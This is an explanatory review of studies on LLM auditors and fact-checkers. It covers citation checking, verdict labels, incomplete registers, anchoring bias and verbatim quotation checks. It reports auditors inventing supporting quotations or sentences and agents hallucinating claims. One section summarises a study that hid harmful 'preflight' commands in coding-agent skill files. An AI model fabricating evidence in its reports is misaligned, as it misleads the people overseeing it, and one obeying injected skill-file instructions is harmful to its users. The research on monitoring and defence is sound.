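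The two lowest-scoring datasets had some of the worst labels. In the cleaned set, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 for AggreFact-CNN and from 50 to 29 for ExpertQA, compared with 50 to 42 for REVEAL. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) had already reported that AggreFact's labels were unreliable. A perfect reader would probably still agree with ExpertQA's original labels well over 60% of the time on that sample, so bad labels explain some of its low score but probably not all of it.

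The convention about outside knowledge doesn't settle the ambiguous cases. In one, a football report mentions "United" and the claim mentions the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, so only a reader who knows the nickname finds support. In others, the document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000, or the document has only part of a person's name. Anyone running an audit can settle many such cases in advance by telling the auditor whether to accept nicknames, rounding and obvious inferences. Worked examples also help. When Seo and colleagues added nine to the prompt, all but one of the twelve general-purpose models improved, and o1's score rose from 85.4 to 88.7.

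### The right case and the wrong page

Another way to get labels is to start with sound citations and break them on purpose. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, did this with citations from American court opinions and from legal briefs, the written arguments lawyers submit to a court. The auditor had to decide whether the cited text supported the statement that cited it.

A legal citation often gives a page as well as a case. In an example from the study, a lawyer writes that an opinion requires notice before a deprivation, meaning that the state must warn people before it takes something from them, and cites "Smith, 500 U.S. at 105". Verma broke citations like this in three ways:

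- **Unrelated case:** a citation from a different legal document replaces the original.
- **Related case:** another case cited earlier in the same document replaces it, such as "Jones, 450 U.S. at 220". This was possible only for court opinions.
- **Wrong page:** the case stays the same and only the page changes, here from 105 to 112, where the court discusses remedies and not notice.

The page about remedies comes from the right case and concerns the same dispute, but it doesn't support the statement about notice. The auditor's prompt contained the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page, so the auditor didn't have to search for anything.

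Three legal analysts with litigation experience checked whether the broken citations were unsound. Each labelled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers, and their labels matched those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The check was limited because the analysts saw the whole cited document, while the models saw only the page, and all three analysts labelled the same citations in just ten cases per collection. According to the paper, seven of the ten from briefs were related-case swaps, which it elsewhere describes as impossible to construct for briefs, so it's unclear how well anyone checked the wrong pages in briefs.

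Across fourteen model configurations, the auditors caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the related ones. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives results for seven configurations. The figures after each arrow come from a second run with stricter instructions.

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: false alarms |
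|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 78% | 35% → 49% | 80% → 89% | 51% → 59% |
| GPT-5 | 56% → 69% | 12% → 17% | 77% → 91% | 14% → 23% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 49% → 66% | 16% → 23% | 64% → 91% | 15% → 24% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 60% → 73% | 13% → 20% | 82% → 89% | 14% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | 54% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | 75% → 91% | 12% → 37% |
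| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 68% | 11% → 14% | 83% → 89% | 12% → 19% |

The figures describe only the models tested, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones. A model can also catch more errors simply by rejecting more citations. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also rejected a third of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and raised the fewest false alarms.

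Faulty labels can't explain the result for court opinions. Some changed pages will support the statement by chance, because judges repeat themselves. But even if 12% did, matching the analysts' rate of disagreement, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning had rightly accepted them all, it would still have missed about a third of the real errors. For briefs, however, bad labels could account for most of what the best models missed, because those models caught 83% of the wrong pages and the analysts agreed with the expected labels only 84% of the time.

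Wrong page numbers were also the hardest error to catch in a second legal benchmark, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). GPT-5, given search tools and excerpts from briefs with planted errors, caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. That is close to GPT-5's 55.5% in Verma's study of opinions, though the reasons for the misses partly differ. GPT-5 had to find the cited text itself in the second benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute some failures to missing page numbers in the free legal databases.

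### Why auditors accept the wrong page

Verma attributes the misses to the models accepting an overlap in topic as support. In one case, a passage cites an opinion for the principle that courts must analyse statements in context, but the citation was altered to lead to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and supplied a supporting sentence that isn't on the page. In about two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page "expressly states" the point or directly supports it.

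The results fit this explanation, since the auditors did worse as the replacement text got closer to the original topic. But they caught most replacements from related cases, which also share the topic, so being from the same case also seems to matter. Memorization may be part of the reason. GPT-5 accepted a wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery*, a well-known 1943 opinion, and attributed to it the words "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement", which appear on another page of the opinion. The model may have recalled them from its training. If so, it judged whether the citation was true of the case, not whether the page it was given supported the statement.

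The stricter instructions required the auditor to check that any quoted words appear in the text and that the cited page, not just the case in general, supports the statement. They also included an example of a citation to the right case but the wrong page. Every model caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. GPT-5 gained 10.5 points on opinions even where the passage quoted nothing, so matching quotations doesn't explain all of the improvement.

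False alarms rose for every model too, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more sceptical without making them more selective. That is a little harsh, since on opinions recall rose more than false alarms did for 13 of the 14 configurations. But an auditor that starts out too lenient can achieve this just by rejecting more of everything. There is clearer evidence that reasoning improves judgement. With high reasoning effort, the share of wrong pages GPT-5.4 caught rose by 11 points in opinions and 18 points in briefs, and its false alarm rate fell slightly on both.

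Whether the stricter instructions are worth using depends on the model and on how common the errors are. If the measured rates held for 1,000 citations from court opinions, 20 of them with a wrong page, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning would find about 15 of the errors with the stricter instructions instead of 12, but its false alarms would rise from about 128 to 191. Claude Opus 4.6 would find about 10 instead of 7, and its false alarms would rise only from 40 to 50.

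## Verdict labels and what to do when the record is silent

LLM-AggreFact labels a claim "unsupported" both when the document contradicts it and when the document doesn't mention its subject. A contradiction means that somebody made a mistake, but in the second case the document may be the wrong one to check.

Auditors work from a closed list of verdicts because free text is hard to count. If one auditor writes that a claim is "broadly borne out" and another that it is "plausible but thin", nobody can tell whether the two agree, or compare either answer with a reference label. A closed list solves this, but the auditor must fit every case to a label, and a reader who sees only the label can't tell how well it fits.

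### Two, three or four labels

Suppose the claim is that Mr Novak left the hotel on 7 March. The table shows the verdict under each of three common lists, for three records.

| What the record contains | Two labels | Three labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register shows that he left on 5 March | Unsupported | Refuted | Refuted |
| The departure date is blank | Unsupported | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
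| The register shows 7 March, but the cleaner's log shows that he had gone by 5 March | Unsupported | Insufficient evidence | Conflicting evidence |

Two labels are enough for a program that publishes a sentence only if a source supports it. They give little help in finding out what went wrong, because all three records get the same verdict. A list with only "supported" and "refuted" is worse because it forces the auditor to guess when the date is blank.

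*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) shows how much the third label can reveal. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, then checked claims from a random sample against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it found 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% without sufficient evidence. With only two labels, about 32% of the claims would have been marked unsupported, and a reader could easily mistake that figure for the error rate.

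The fourth label is for records with conflicting evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the auditor may use it only if the evidence both supports and refutes part of a claim and nothing in the record resolves the conflict. The auditor must then cite both sides. If a later note in the hotel's files explained that the cleaner had confused two rooms, the verdict on Mr Novak would go back to "supported". A three-label list has no good label for an unresolved conflict. Auditors usually choose "insufficient evidence", which hides the fact that the record contains evidence on both sides.

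More labels help only if auditors use them correctly, and auditors often get the harder ones wrong. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, uses all four labels. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second public competition on AVeriTeC scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models chose "refuted" too often on the same collection. The labels themselves cause some of the errors, because evidence that contradicts part of a claim can count as a refutation or as insufficient, depending on how strict the labeller was.

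Models also differ in the kind of mistake they make. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared three freely downloadable models on scientific claims. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 tended to answer "not enough evidence" when the evidence settled the matter. Mistral made the opposite mistake. It labeled 179 claims as supported when the correct answer was "not enough evidence", compared with 35 for Qwen3.

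In the same study, the researchers paired each model with a smaller program trained to compare a claim with a passage, and recorded "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. This label then covered 64% to 72% of the claims, although it was correct for only 50%. An "insufficient evidence" verdict should be a finding about the record, which it no longer is if it can also mean that two programs disagreed or that the auditor declined to give a verdict.

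### When silence counts as evidence

The two labels most often confused are "the record does not mention X" and "the record shows that X is false". Saeed and Razniewski's prompt states that absence of evidence is "NOT evidence of absence", and it allows the auditor to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim. The prompt gives the example of a claim that a school opened in 1920. If the evidence gives the founding year as 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art, it is insufficient.

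They adopted the rule because, in their account, an auditor without it treats a missing mention as a refutation. This would inflate the count of false claims and blur the distinction they set out to measure, between an error and a gap in the evidence. They don't report a run without the rule, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Even with the rule, "refuted" was the least reliable verdict. A person who reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. For evidence from other websites, the person agreed with only seven of ten refutations. Saeed and Razniewski also added code that changed "refuted" to "insufficient" if the auditor's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of refutations. The check is crude, because it would also change a valid refutation if the auditor wrote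 that the evidence gives 1850 and does not mention 1920.

Silence is not evidence that a claim is true, either. Saeed and Razniewski seem to overlook this when they interpret their results. As the articles moved to more obscure subjects, the share of supported claims fell from 94% to 56%, while refuted claims stayed at 2% or less. They conclude that the model was not making more false statements and that the evidence didn't cover the model's knowledge. But the unsupported claims could be true or invented, and a model has more opportunity to invent when it writes about obscure subjects, so the data fit both explanations.

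*ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system that searches the web, prompts its model to answer "refuted" if no credible source supports the claim. This rule makes sense only when evidence would exist if the claim were true. It suits a claim that a famous politician died this morning, because news sites would have reported the death, but not a claim about what a shopkeeper had for breakfast, which probably nobody would have recorded.

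A register is useful in the same way when it is complete. If a hotel enters every overnight guest, and Ms Kaya isn't in the register for 5 March, the register supports the claim that she didn't stay that night. Database designers call this a closed-world assumption, which means treating anything the database doesn't list as false. It requires three things:

- the register covers this kind of event (a guest list is no evidence about who ate in the restaurant)
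- the people or programs that keep it enter every such event
- the auditor has the whole register for the period, and not an extract

The absence of an entry is stronger evidence when the record is more complete. Suppose that, before anyone checks the register, Ms Kaya is as likely to have stayed as not. If the register captures 99% of guests, the absence of her name leaves about a 1% chance that she stayed. If it captures only 70%, the chance is 23%.

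An auditor usually can't tell from the register whether anything is missing, so the person running the audit has to supply that information. The same is true of a transcript. If the software running an agent records every tool call, a transcript with no call to the email tool is good evidence that the agent didn't use that tool. It is weaker evidence that the agent sent no email, because the agent could have sent one with a script.

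### One verdict on the record and another on the facts

An auditor can give two verdicts instead of using one label to answer two questions. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for 230 financial questions taken from real requests and answered by 18 combinations of model and agent software.

The auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, first decides whether the agent's transcript supports every important part of a claim. Material that the tools returned counts as support, and so does arithmetic on figures that appear in the transcript. The agent's own reasoning doesn't count. The auditor then decides whether the claim is true, and may search for outside sources. It can answer "verified", "refuted" or "unverified", and its instructions contain a version of the LLMpedia rule, that "failure to find support is not a contradiction". These are four of the published cases:

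| Claim in the agent's answer | Support in the transcript | Verdict on fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop Mart's shares are up 16.6% this year | None: a report the agent had retrieved shows an 18% fall | Refuted | Hallucinated |
| The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and the return investors demand | None: the agent retrieved no definition | Verified | Verified but ungrounded |
| Core property yields 5–5.5% when borrowing is expensive | None: the sources don't give that range | Unverified | Unverified |
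| Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 | Yes: reading notes the agent retrieved give that figure | Refuted: the book itself gives about 2.5% | Grounded |

A single label would mishandle at least two of these claims. The definition of the cost of capital is correct, but an auditor who checked only the transcript would mark it unsupported. If all unsupported claims counted as hallucinations, 43% to 91% of the flagged claims would be true, depending on the agent. The inflation figure is wrong, but the agent copied it accurately, so the remedy is a better source.

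The two verdicts can also rank agents in opposite orders. GPT-6 Astra made a claim that was true but had no support in the transcript 14.8% of the time, and 0.9% of its answers contained a hallucination. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in an agent program called Pi, the figures were 1.5% and 41.7%. DeepSeek's answers averaged 127 claims and Astra's 32, which explains part of the difference in hallucinations, but DeepSeek's hallucination rate per claim was also much higher.

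Financial experts checked samples of both verdicts and agreed with the auditor on about 92% of claims for each, roughly as often as they agreed with one another.

The scheme has a weakness when the transcript is incomplete. The auditor has a separate label for material it couldn't read or finish searching, but the published results combine this label with "ungrounded". The researchers had only partial transcripts for two commercial agents, DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro, and the auditor found support for just 12% of DuMate's claims and 1% of Seed-2.1-pro's. Those figures probably reflect the missing records more than the agents' behavior. The missing records may also inflate the two agents' hallucination rates, since an error copied from a source that the transcript omits looks like an invention.

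### A register with half its entries missing

Shah, Kakade and Patel (*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, 2026) tested what auditors do when a register has gaps but the documents in front of them contain evidence of what is missing. They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that set out internet standards and related advice. A newer RFC often replaces an older one, and citing the older one after that is a mistake. The publisher's index records each replacement.

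Shah and colleagues chose 48 cases in which one document replaced another. For each case, they wrote a question and four answers to audit. The question asked which document specifies something on a given date. In one case, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, a document on mobile networks, in August 2011.

| Item | What the answer cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312, for a date in October 2026 | Flag: replaced |
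| Control | RFC 6342, for the same date | Pass |
| Date control | RFC 6312, for a date before the replacement existed | Pass |
| Decoy | An older document from another pair, which a newer one updated but did not replace | Pass |

The sound answers reveal which auditors take shortcuts. An auditor that objects to every old document will flag the date control, and one that objects whenever a newer document exists on the same subject will flag the decoy. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls.

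The researchers gave the auditor the title, date and abstract of both documents. They removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the auditor had to infer it. In most conditions they added one line from the register about the cited document. They counted a fault as caught only if the auditor named the cited document and gave "replaced" as the reason; objections to the document's content did not count.

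With a correct register, the four models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the register does the same, so this test shows almost nothing about a model's judgement. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements, so the register listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". Each cell in the table gives the number of these 24 faults the model caught, then the number of false alarms it raised on all 48 decoys.

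| Model | No register line | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

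Every model did worse with the "in force" register line than without it, and no model caught a problem when the line was present that it had missed when the line was absent. In 75 of the 77 misses, the model passed the answer without raising any problem, so a reader of the output would have had no hint that the documents suggested the answer was wrong.

The "no replacement recorded" column is the most relevant to silent records. This line is true, unlike "in force", and reports only that the register has no entry. Yet models shown the line caught far fewer faults than they did from the documents alone. They treated a missing entry as if it showed that no replacement existed.

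Shah and colleagues accept that trusting the register was defensible. The prompt presented the line as the result of an "amendment record lookup" and gave no sign that the register was incomplete. On the decoys, where the register was right, trusting it removed most of the false alarms. The models made a closed-world assumption, treating the register as complete, without being told whether to do so.

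Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of their lost catches when the researchers labelled the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or warned the models that the register omitted some replacements. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, because it had only eight catches to regain. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches.

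With the warning, the false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 flagged eight decoys, as many as it did without any register line. Shah and colleagues infer that the models switched from relying on the register to relying on the documents, instead of weighing the two against each other.

Whether the warning is worth adding therefore depends on how many entries the register is missing. In a set of 1,000 citations, 100 might be to replaced documents and 200 to documents that a newer one has updated but not replaced. If the register lacks 5 of the 100 replacements and GPT-5.5's measured rates hold, the warning would add about three catches and 33 false alarms. If the register lacks 50, the warning would add about 29 catches and the same number of false alarms as before.

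The list of permitted reasons also mattered. At first, auditors had no way to report that the register and the documents disagreed. When the researchers added this option, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 gaps, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. Gemini had apparently detected many of these conflicts earlier but passed them without reporting them. A "conflicting evidence" label can therefore reveal what some models have detected, though it may make almost no difference for others.

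Shah and colleagues state several limits. The sample of 24 gaps is small. A second random deletion produced the same drop for all four models, but half of its gaps were also in the first, so the result rests on 36 different replacements. The results also depend a good deal on which gaps are chosen. Of the catches Claude had made from the documents alone, it lost one of 11 in the pilot and eight of 17 in the main test. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, though the overall drop is much less so.

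The documents may also have been unusually easy to judge without a register. A new RFC usually repeats much of the abstract of the one it replaces, while an update usually doesn't, so a model could do well by noticing the resemblance. A contract amendment may look nothing like the original contract. Some of the decoys are debatable, because the newer document introduces a new version of a protocol and a reader might well prefer it. The researchers also deleted entries at random, while real registers tend to lack particular entries, such as the most recent changes.

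The results cover four models, and the three commercial ones already have successors, which *AgenticFinBench* tested as financial agents. Shah and colleagues have published their test, so anyone can repeat it on newer models.

### Earlier verdicts and scores

The "in force" line is someone else's conclusion. Auditors often receive such conclusions, such as a score from an earlier round or another tool's output, along with the evidence. Several studies have found that the auditors' verdicts drift towards these conclusions.

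In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 texts out of 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 0.7 points on average and passed 22 percentage points fewer texts, and GPT-4.1 dropped by 0.4 points and passed 14 percentage points fewer. The prompt also changed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score.

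Fixed labels had a similar effect. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 messages from a company's compliance system. For 222 messages that an earlier model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 found the right label for 48 of them on its own and for 25 when it could see the wrong label. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a second auditor to correct the first, because the second is least useful where the first was wrong.

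Following a label is a mistake only when the label is less reliable than the auditor. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided whether to approve requests after seeing three past cases. Changing the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. It agreed with people's answers about 20 points more often when the recorded outcomes matched those answers, and about 19 points less often when they contradicted them. Only four of the seven models tested shifted towards the recorded outcomes.

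Tools can have the same influence. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results tools returned to agents. One group of models answered 85% to 94% of the questions correctly unaided, but adopted the corrupted result on about half or more of the questions they could otherwise answer.

Reassuring statements may be more dangerous than alarming ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. An "in force" line in a register is the same kind of reassurance as the first type of note, and it gives the auditor no reason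 to look further.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found the opposite pattern in auditors of agent transcripts. On four of five datasets, a planted opinion that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than an opinion that it had succeeded. The two results may be compatible, because an auditor can quickly check a note about one missing line of code, but an opinion about a whole run gives it nothing specific to check. Planted opinions also had more effect when they were worded as factual conclusions than when they were worded as requests to check for something.

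Telling the auditor to ignore earlier conclusions does not work reliably. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance data, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy, but it did not improve the numerical scores in the one case where they tested it. In Liu and Gao's study, the best instruction worked on the first set of code but failed on the next. When the notes gave false reassurance, one model's accuracy rose by 12 points if it checked each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

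Where possible, it is safer to keep the earlier conclusion out of the prompt and compare it with the model's verdict afterwards. Shah and colleagues' counts give a rough estimate of how this would work for a register. Suppose GPT-5.5 judges only the documents, a program looks up the register separately, and a person reviews every case where GPT-5.5 answers "replaced" but the register has no replacement. That person would see 23 of the 24 missing entries, along with eight decoys and one other sound answer. In a register with fewer gaps, a larger share of the cases would be false alarms, but the reviewer would still see the disagreement.

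## Citation rules and what a checked quotation proves

Suppose an auditor decides that the hotel's register supports the claim that Mr Novak left on 7 March. It cites line 12 and quotes the words "Novak, room 12, 4–7 March". How much the citation adds to the verdict depends on which of four things someone then checks.

| Question | In the hotel example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited place exist? | The register has a line 12 | Ordinary code |
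| Does the quotation occur there? | Line 12 contains those words | Ordinary code, with a rule for what counts as a match |
| Does the quotation support the claim? | The line gives 7 March as the departure date | A reader who compares the passage with the claim |
| Did the auditor leave out contrary evidence? | Line 30 corrects the date to 5 March | A reader who searches the rest of the record |

This citation passes the first three checks, and the verdict is still wrong. A verbatim check settles only the second question, by showing that the auditor didn't invent the passage. That is useful to know, but it is little evidence of whether the verdict is right.

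### From a message number to the message

The simplest citation is a message number. Inspect Scout, a program for auditing transcripts, labels the messages M1, M2 and so on before the auditor reads them. Its standard prompt, which Meridian Labs' guide *LLM Scanner* reproduces, instructs the auditor to include the relevant message numbers in its explanation. In the guide's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. Asked whether the assistant refused, the auditor answers yes and cites M2 in its explanation. Scout finds the label and attaches the original message's permanent identifier, so that a reviewer can open the message.

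Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes the function that does this. It looks up the labels in the explanation but doesn't compare the explanation with the cited message. If the auditor had written M1 by mistake, the link would still have worked, but it would have led to the user's request. Scout also leaves out system messages, which contain the developer's standing instructions to the agent, unless the user changes the setting. By default, then, the auditor never sees those instructions and can't cite one that the agent broke.

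Other tools build the request for citations into the output format. In Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research lab Transluce, a user can mark a field of the auditor's answer as needing citations. Scout has a similar feature for structured answers, and adds an explanation field if the user hasn't defined one. A required field ensures that the auditor writes something, but not that it cites the right message.

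### A true quotation that fails the match

The strictest verbatim check accepts a quotation only if it appears in the record as one unbroken string of characters, so it rejects many true quotations. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of legal questions and answers based on Canadian statutes, contains a clear example. One answer, about a law that restricts home purchases by foreigners, cites the law's definition of a foreigner. The citation begins "non-Canadian means... (b) a corporation" and goes on to describe companies set up under foreign law.

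In the statute, paragraph (a) comes between "means" and "(b)", so a strict search for the quotation with its three dots finds nothing. But a lawyer would quote one item from a list this way. A less strict program splits the quotation at the dots, searches for each piece and finds both.

Xu and colleagues noticed that Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model writing their answers, often joined pieces of text with ellipses, although its prompt prohibited this. They therefore sorted quotations into six tiers and removed any question with a citation in the last two.

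| Tier | What the program accepts |
|---|---|
| Exact | The same string, character for character |
| Normalised | The same string once spacing and bold or italic marks are ignored |
| Cleaned | As above, also ignoring quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation |
| Assembled | Separate pieces, each of which occurs word for word |
| Partial | At least half of the pieces occur |
| Unsupported | None of the above |

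("Unsupported" here means only that the program couldn't find the quotation.)

The first three tiers are nearly harmless, but the fourth can let a false quotation through. The same Canadian law bans non-Canadians from buying homes but exempts foreign states buying them for their diplomats. An auditor could join a piece of each provision to produce "it is prohibited for a non-Canadian to purchase... residential property for diplomatic or consular purposes". Both pieces are in the law, but together they forbid what the law expressly allows a foreign state to do. This quotation is made up, but it would be placed in the "assembled" tier and accepted.

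Requiring the pieces to appear in their original order wouldn't catch the made-up quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers by a different group from the one behind LongRCA Bench, uses that rule and also ignores pieces shorter than ten characters. The quotation passes both rules. A reviewer would probably catch it by reading the text between the two pieces, so a tool that accepts joined quotations should link to each piece and show the text between them.

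### How often the quotation is missing

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI assistants help professionals break their own codes of ethics, measured how much the matching rule matters. An auditor based on the model Qwen3.6-27B read a rule from a Russian professional code, a request and an assistant's answer. If it found a violation, it had to quote the offending part of the answer. The researchers then searched the answers for the quotations behind 1,343 verdicts that an answer had violated a prohibition.

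| Result of the search | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found word for word | 837 | 62.3% |
| Found once formatting symbols are ignored | 288 | 21.4% |
| Found in part, shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
| Absent from the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

Most of the failures occurred because the auditor left out formatting symbols, such as the asterisks around bold text, when it quoted the assistants' answers. A rule that discarded every verdict without a strict match would have removed 506 verdicts, including 421 whose quotations were in the answer in some form. That would have been a serious mistake, because the auditor's judgements on whether an answer broke a rule agreed closely with those of human specialists.

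Anichkov and colleagues set a target of 95% before the test. They missed it under both the strict rule and the tolerant one, which gave 93.7%. The tolerant rule is a little lenient, because shortening or reordering a sentence can change its meaning. Counting only the first two rows gives 83.8%. An absent quotation doesn't make the verdict wrong, because the auditor may have paraphrased a real violation. A reviewer then has to find the passage without help.

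Newer and larger models copy text much more reliably. In the medical study, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the check, after small allowances for formatting in Opus's case. Only 66.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations and 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's passed.

The check is most valuable when the auditor might be quoting from memory. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to answer legal questions with the statute provided, and could not trace 19.5% of its quotations to the text. When they withheld the statute, the model kept quoting in the same fluent style, but the untraceable share rose to 83.2%.

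### Discarding verdicts that have no matching quotation

A verbatim check can also change the result of an audit. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied skill files, which are instructions that a coding agent loads to learn how to do a kind of task. They hid harmful commands in these files, presented as a "preflight" step that the agent had to run first. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, then read each transcript and judged whether the attack had succeeded, meaning that the agent had said it would run the command or had confirmed running it. Each model had to quote at least one line as proof.

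The auditors had to quote the transcript, but in early runs one of the three invented the supporting quotation in most of the successes it reported. Yang and colleagues therefore added a program that discards a success verdict unless at least one quoted line occurs in the transcript. The program accepts either the whole line or any six consecutive words of it. The six-word option allows for harmless changes, such as a file path that the agent's software put in front of the line.

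A second rule deals with auditors that quote accurately but draw the opposite conclusion. For example, an auditor might report that an attack succeeded and cite as proof the agent's words "I did not execute the preflight". The program looks for refusal phrases, and if every matching line contains only refusals, it changes the verdict to failure. Both rules can only remove reported successes, so they reduce false alarms but do not catch attacks that the auditors missed.

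One of the published transcripts shows how a wrong verdict could still pass. The agent, Qwen Code, writes that, according to the skills file, "I need to run the preflight first." It then looks at the script, finds code that reads a sensitive system file, and decides not to run the script. An auditor could report success and quote only "I need to run the preflight". That quotation is in the transcript and contains no refusal, so neither rule would remove the verdict.

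Errors like these seem to have been common. Llama-3-8B reported success in 94.8% of Qwen Code's runs, but one of the researchers labelled a sample of transcripts by hand, and the success rate estimated from those labels was 70.9%. If that estimate is right, at least a quarter of Llama's success verdicts were wrong, although the program had found a matching quotation for each. All three auditors were small and old by the standards of 2026, and a stronger model would probably misread fewer transcripts. The citation rules would work the same way with any model.

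### Real quotations and wrong answers

*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how little a real quotation can guarantee. The study examines what an outsider can infer about a company from its public documents. Four models each read the whole public record of 16 invented firms and answered up to 128 questions about each, such as whether it was preparing to raise money. They were instructed to use only the record, answer "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient, and cite exact quotations.

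In the table, an answer is quote-backed if every quotation it cites appears word for word in the cited document. The last two columns come from a blind audit, in which a judge read the question, the answer and the cited documents without knowing the correct answer.

| Model | Cited answers with only verbatim quotations | Quote-backed answers that were right | Right, quote-backed answers that the quotation establishes | The same, after adding articles that state more of the facts |
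|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 73% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 56% | 3% | 48% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 50% | 27% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92% | 49% | 30% | 74% |

Between 1% and 30% of the cited answers contained a quotation that wasn't verbatim. Removing those answers left a set that was right only 49% to 73% of the time. Gemma's quotations were nearly always real, but its quote-backed answers were wrong slightly more often than right.

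Al Ameen calculated those accuracy figures by scoring the answers against the firms' private facts, which the public record may not reveal or may even misrepresent. A model could therefore read a document faithfully and still be marked wrong. The blind audit measures more directly whether the quotations support the answers, and its results are worse. Of Mistral's 397 quote-backed answers, only 42, about one in ten, were both right and established by the quotation.

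Many right answers have irrelevant quotations because the usual answer to many of the questions is "no". Most firms aren't about to be bought, for example, and firms don't publish notices saying that no sale is planned. A model that guesses "no" will usually be right, and it can then attach a real sentence on a related subject. In one case, a model answered that no funding round was under way and quoted a sentence about the previous year's accounts. It could have answered "undetermined", which would have been better.

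The last column supports this explanation. Al Ameen added 64 articles and interviews that plainly stated 363 of the missing facts, and a much larger share of every model's right answers then had a quotation that established them. Models seem to cite reasonably well when the record contains the evidence, but they often quote something even when it doesn't, and the verbatim check can't distinguish those quotations from ones that establish the answer.

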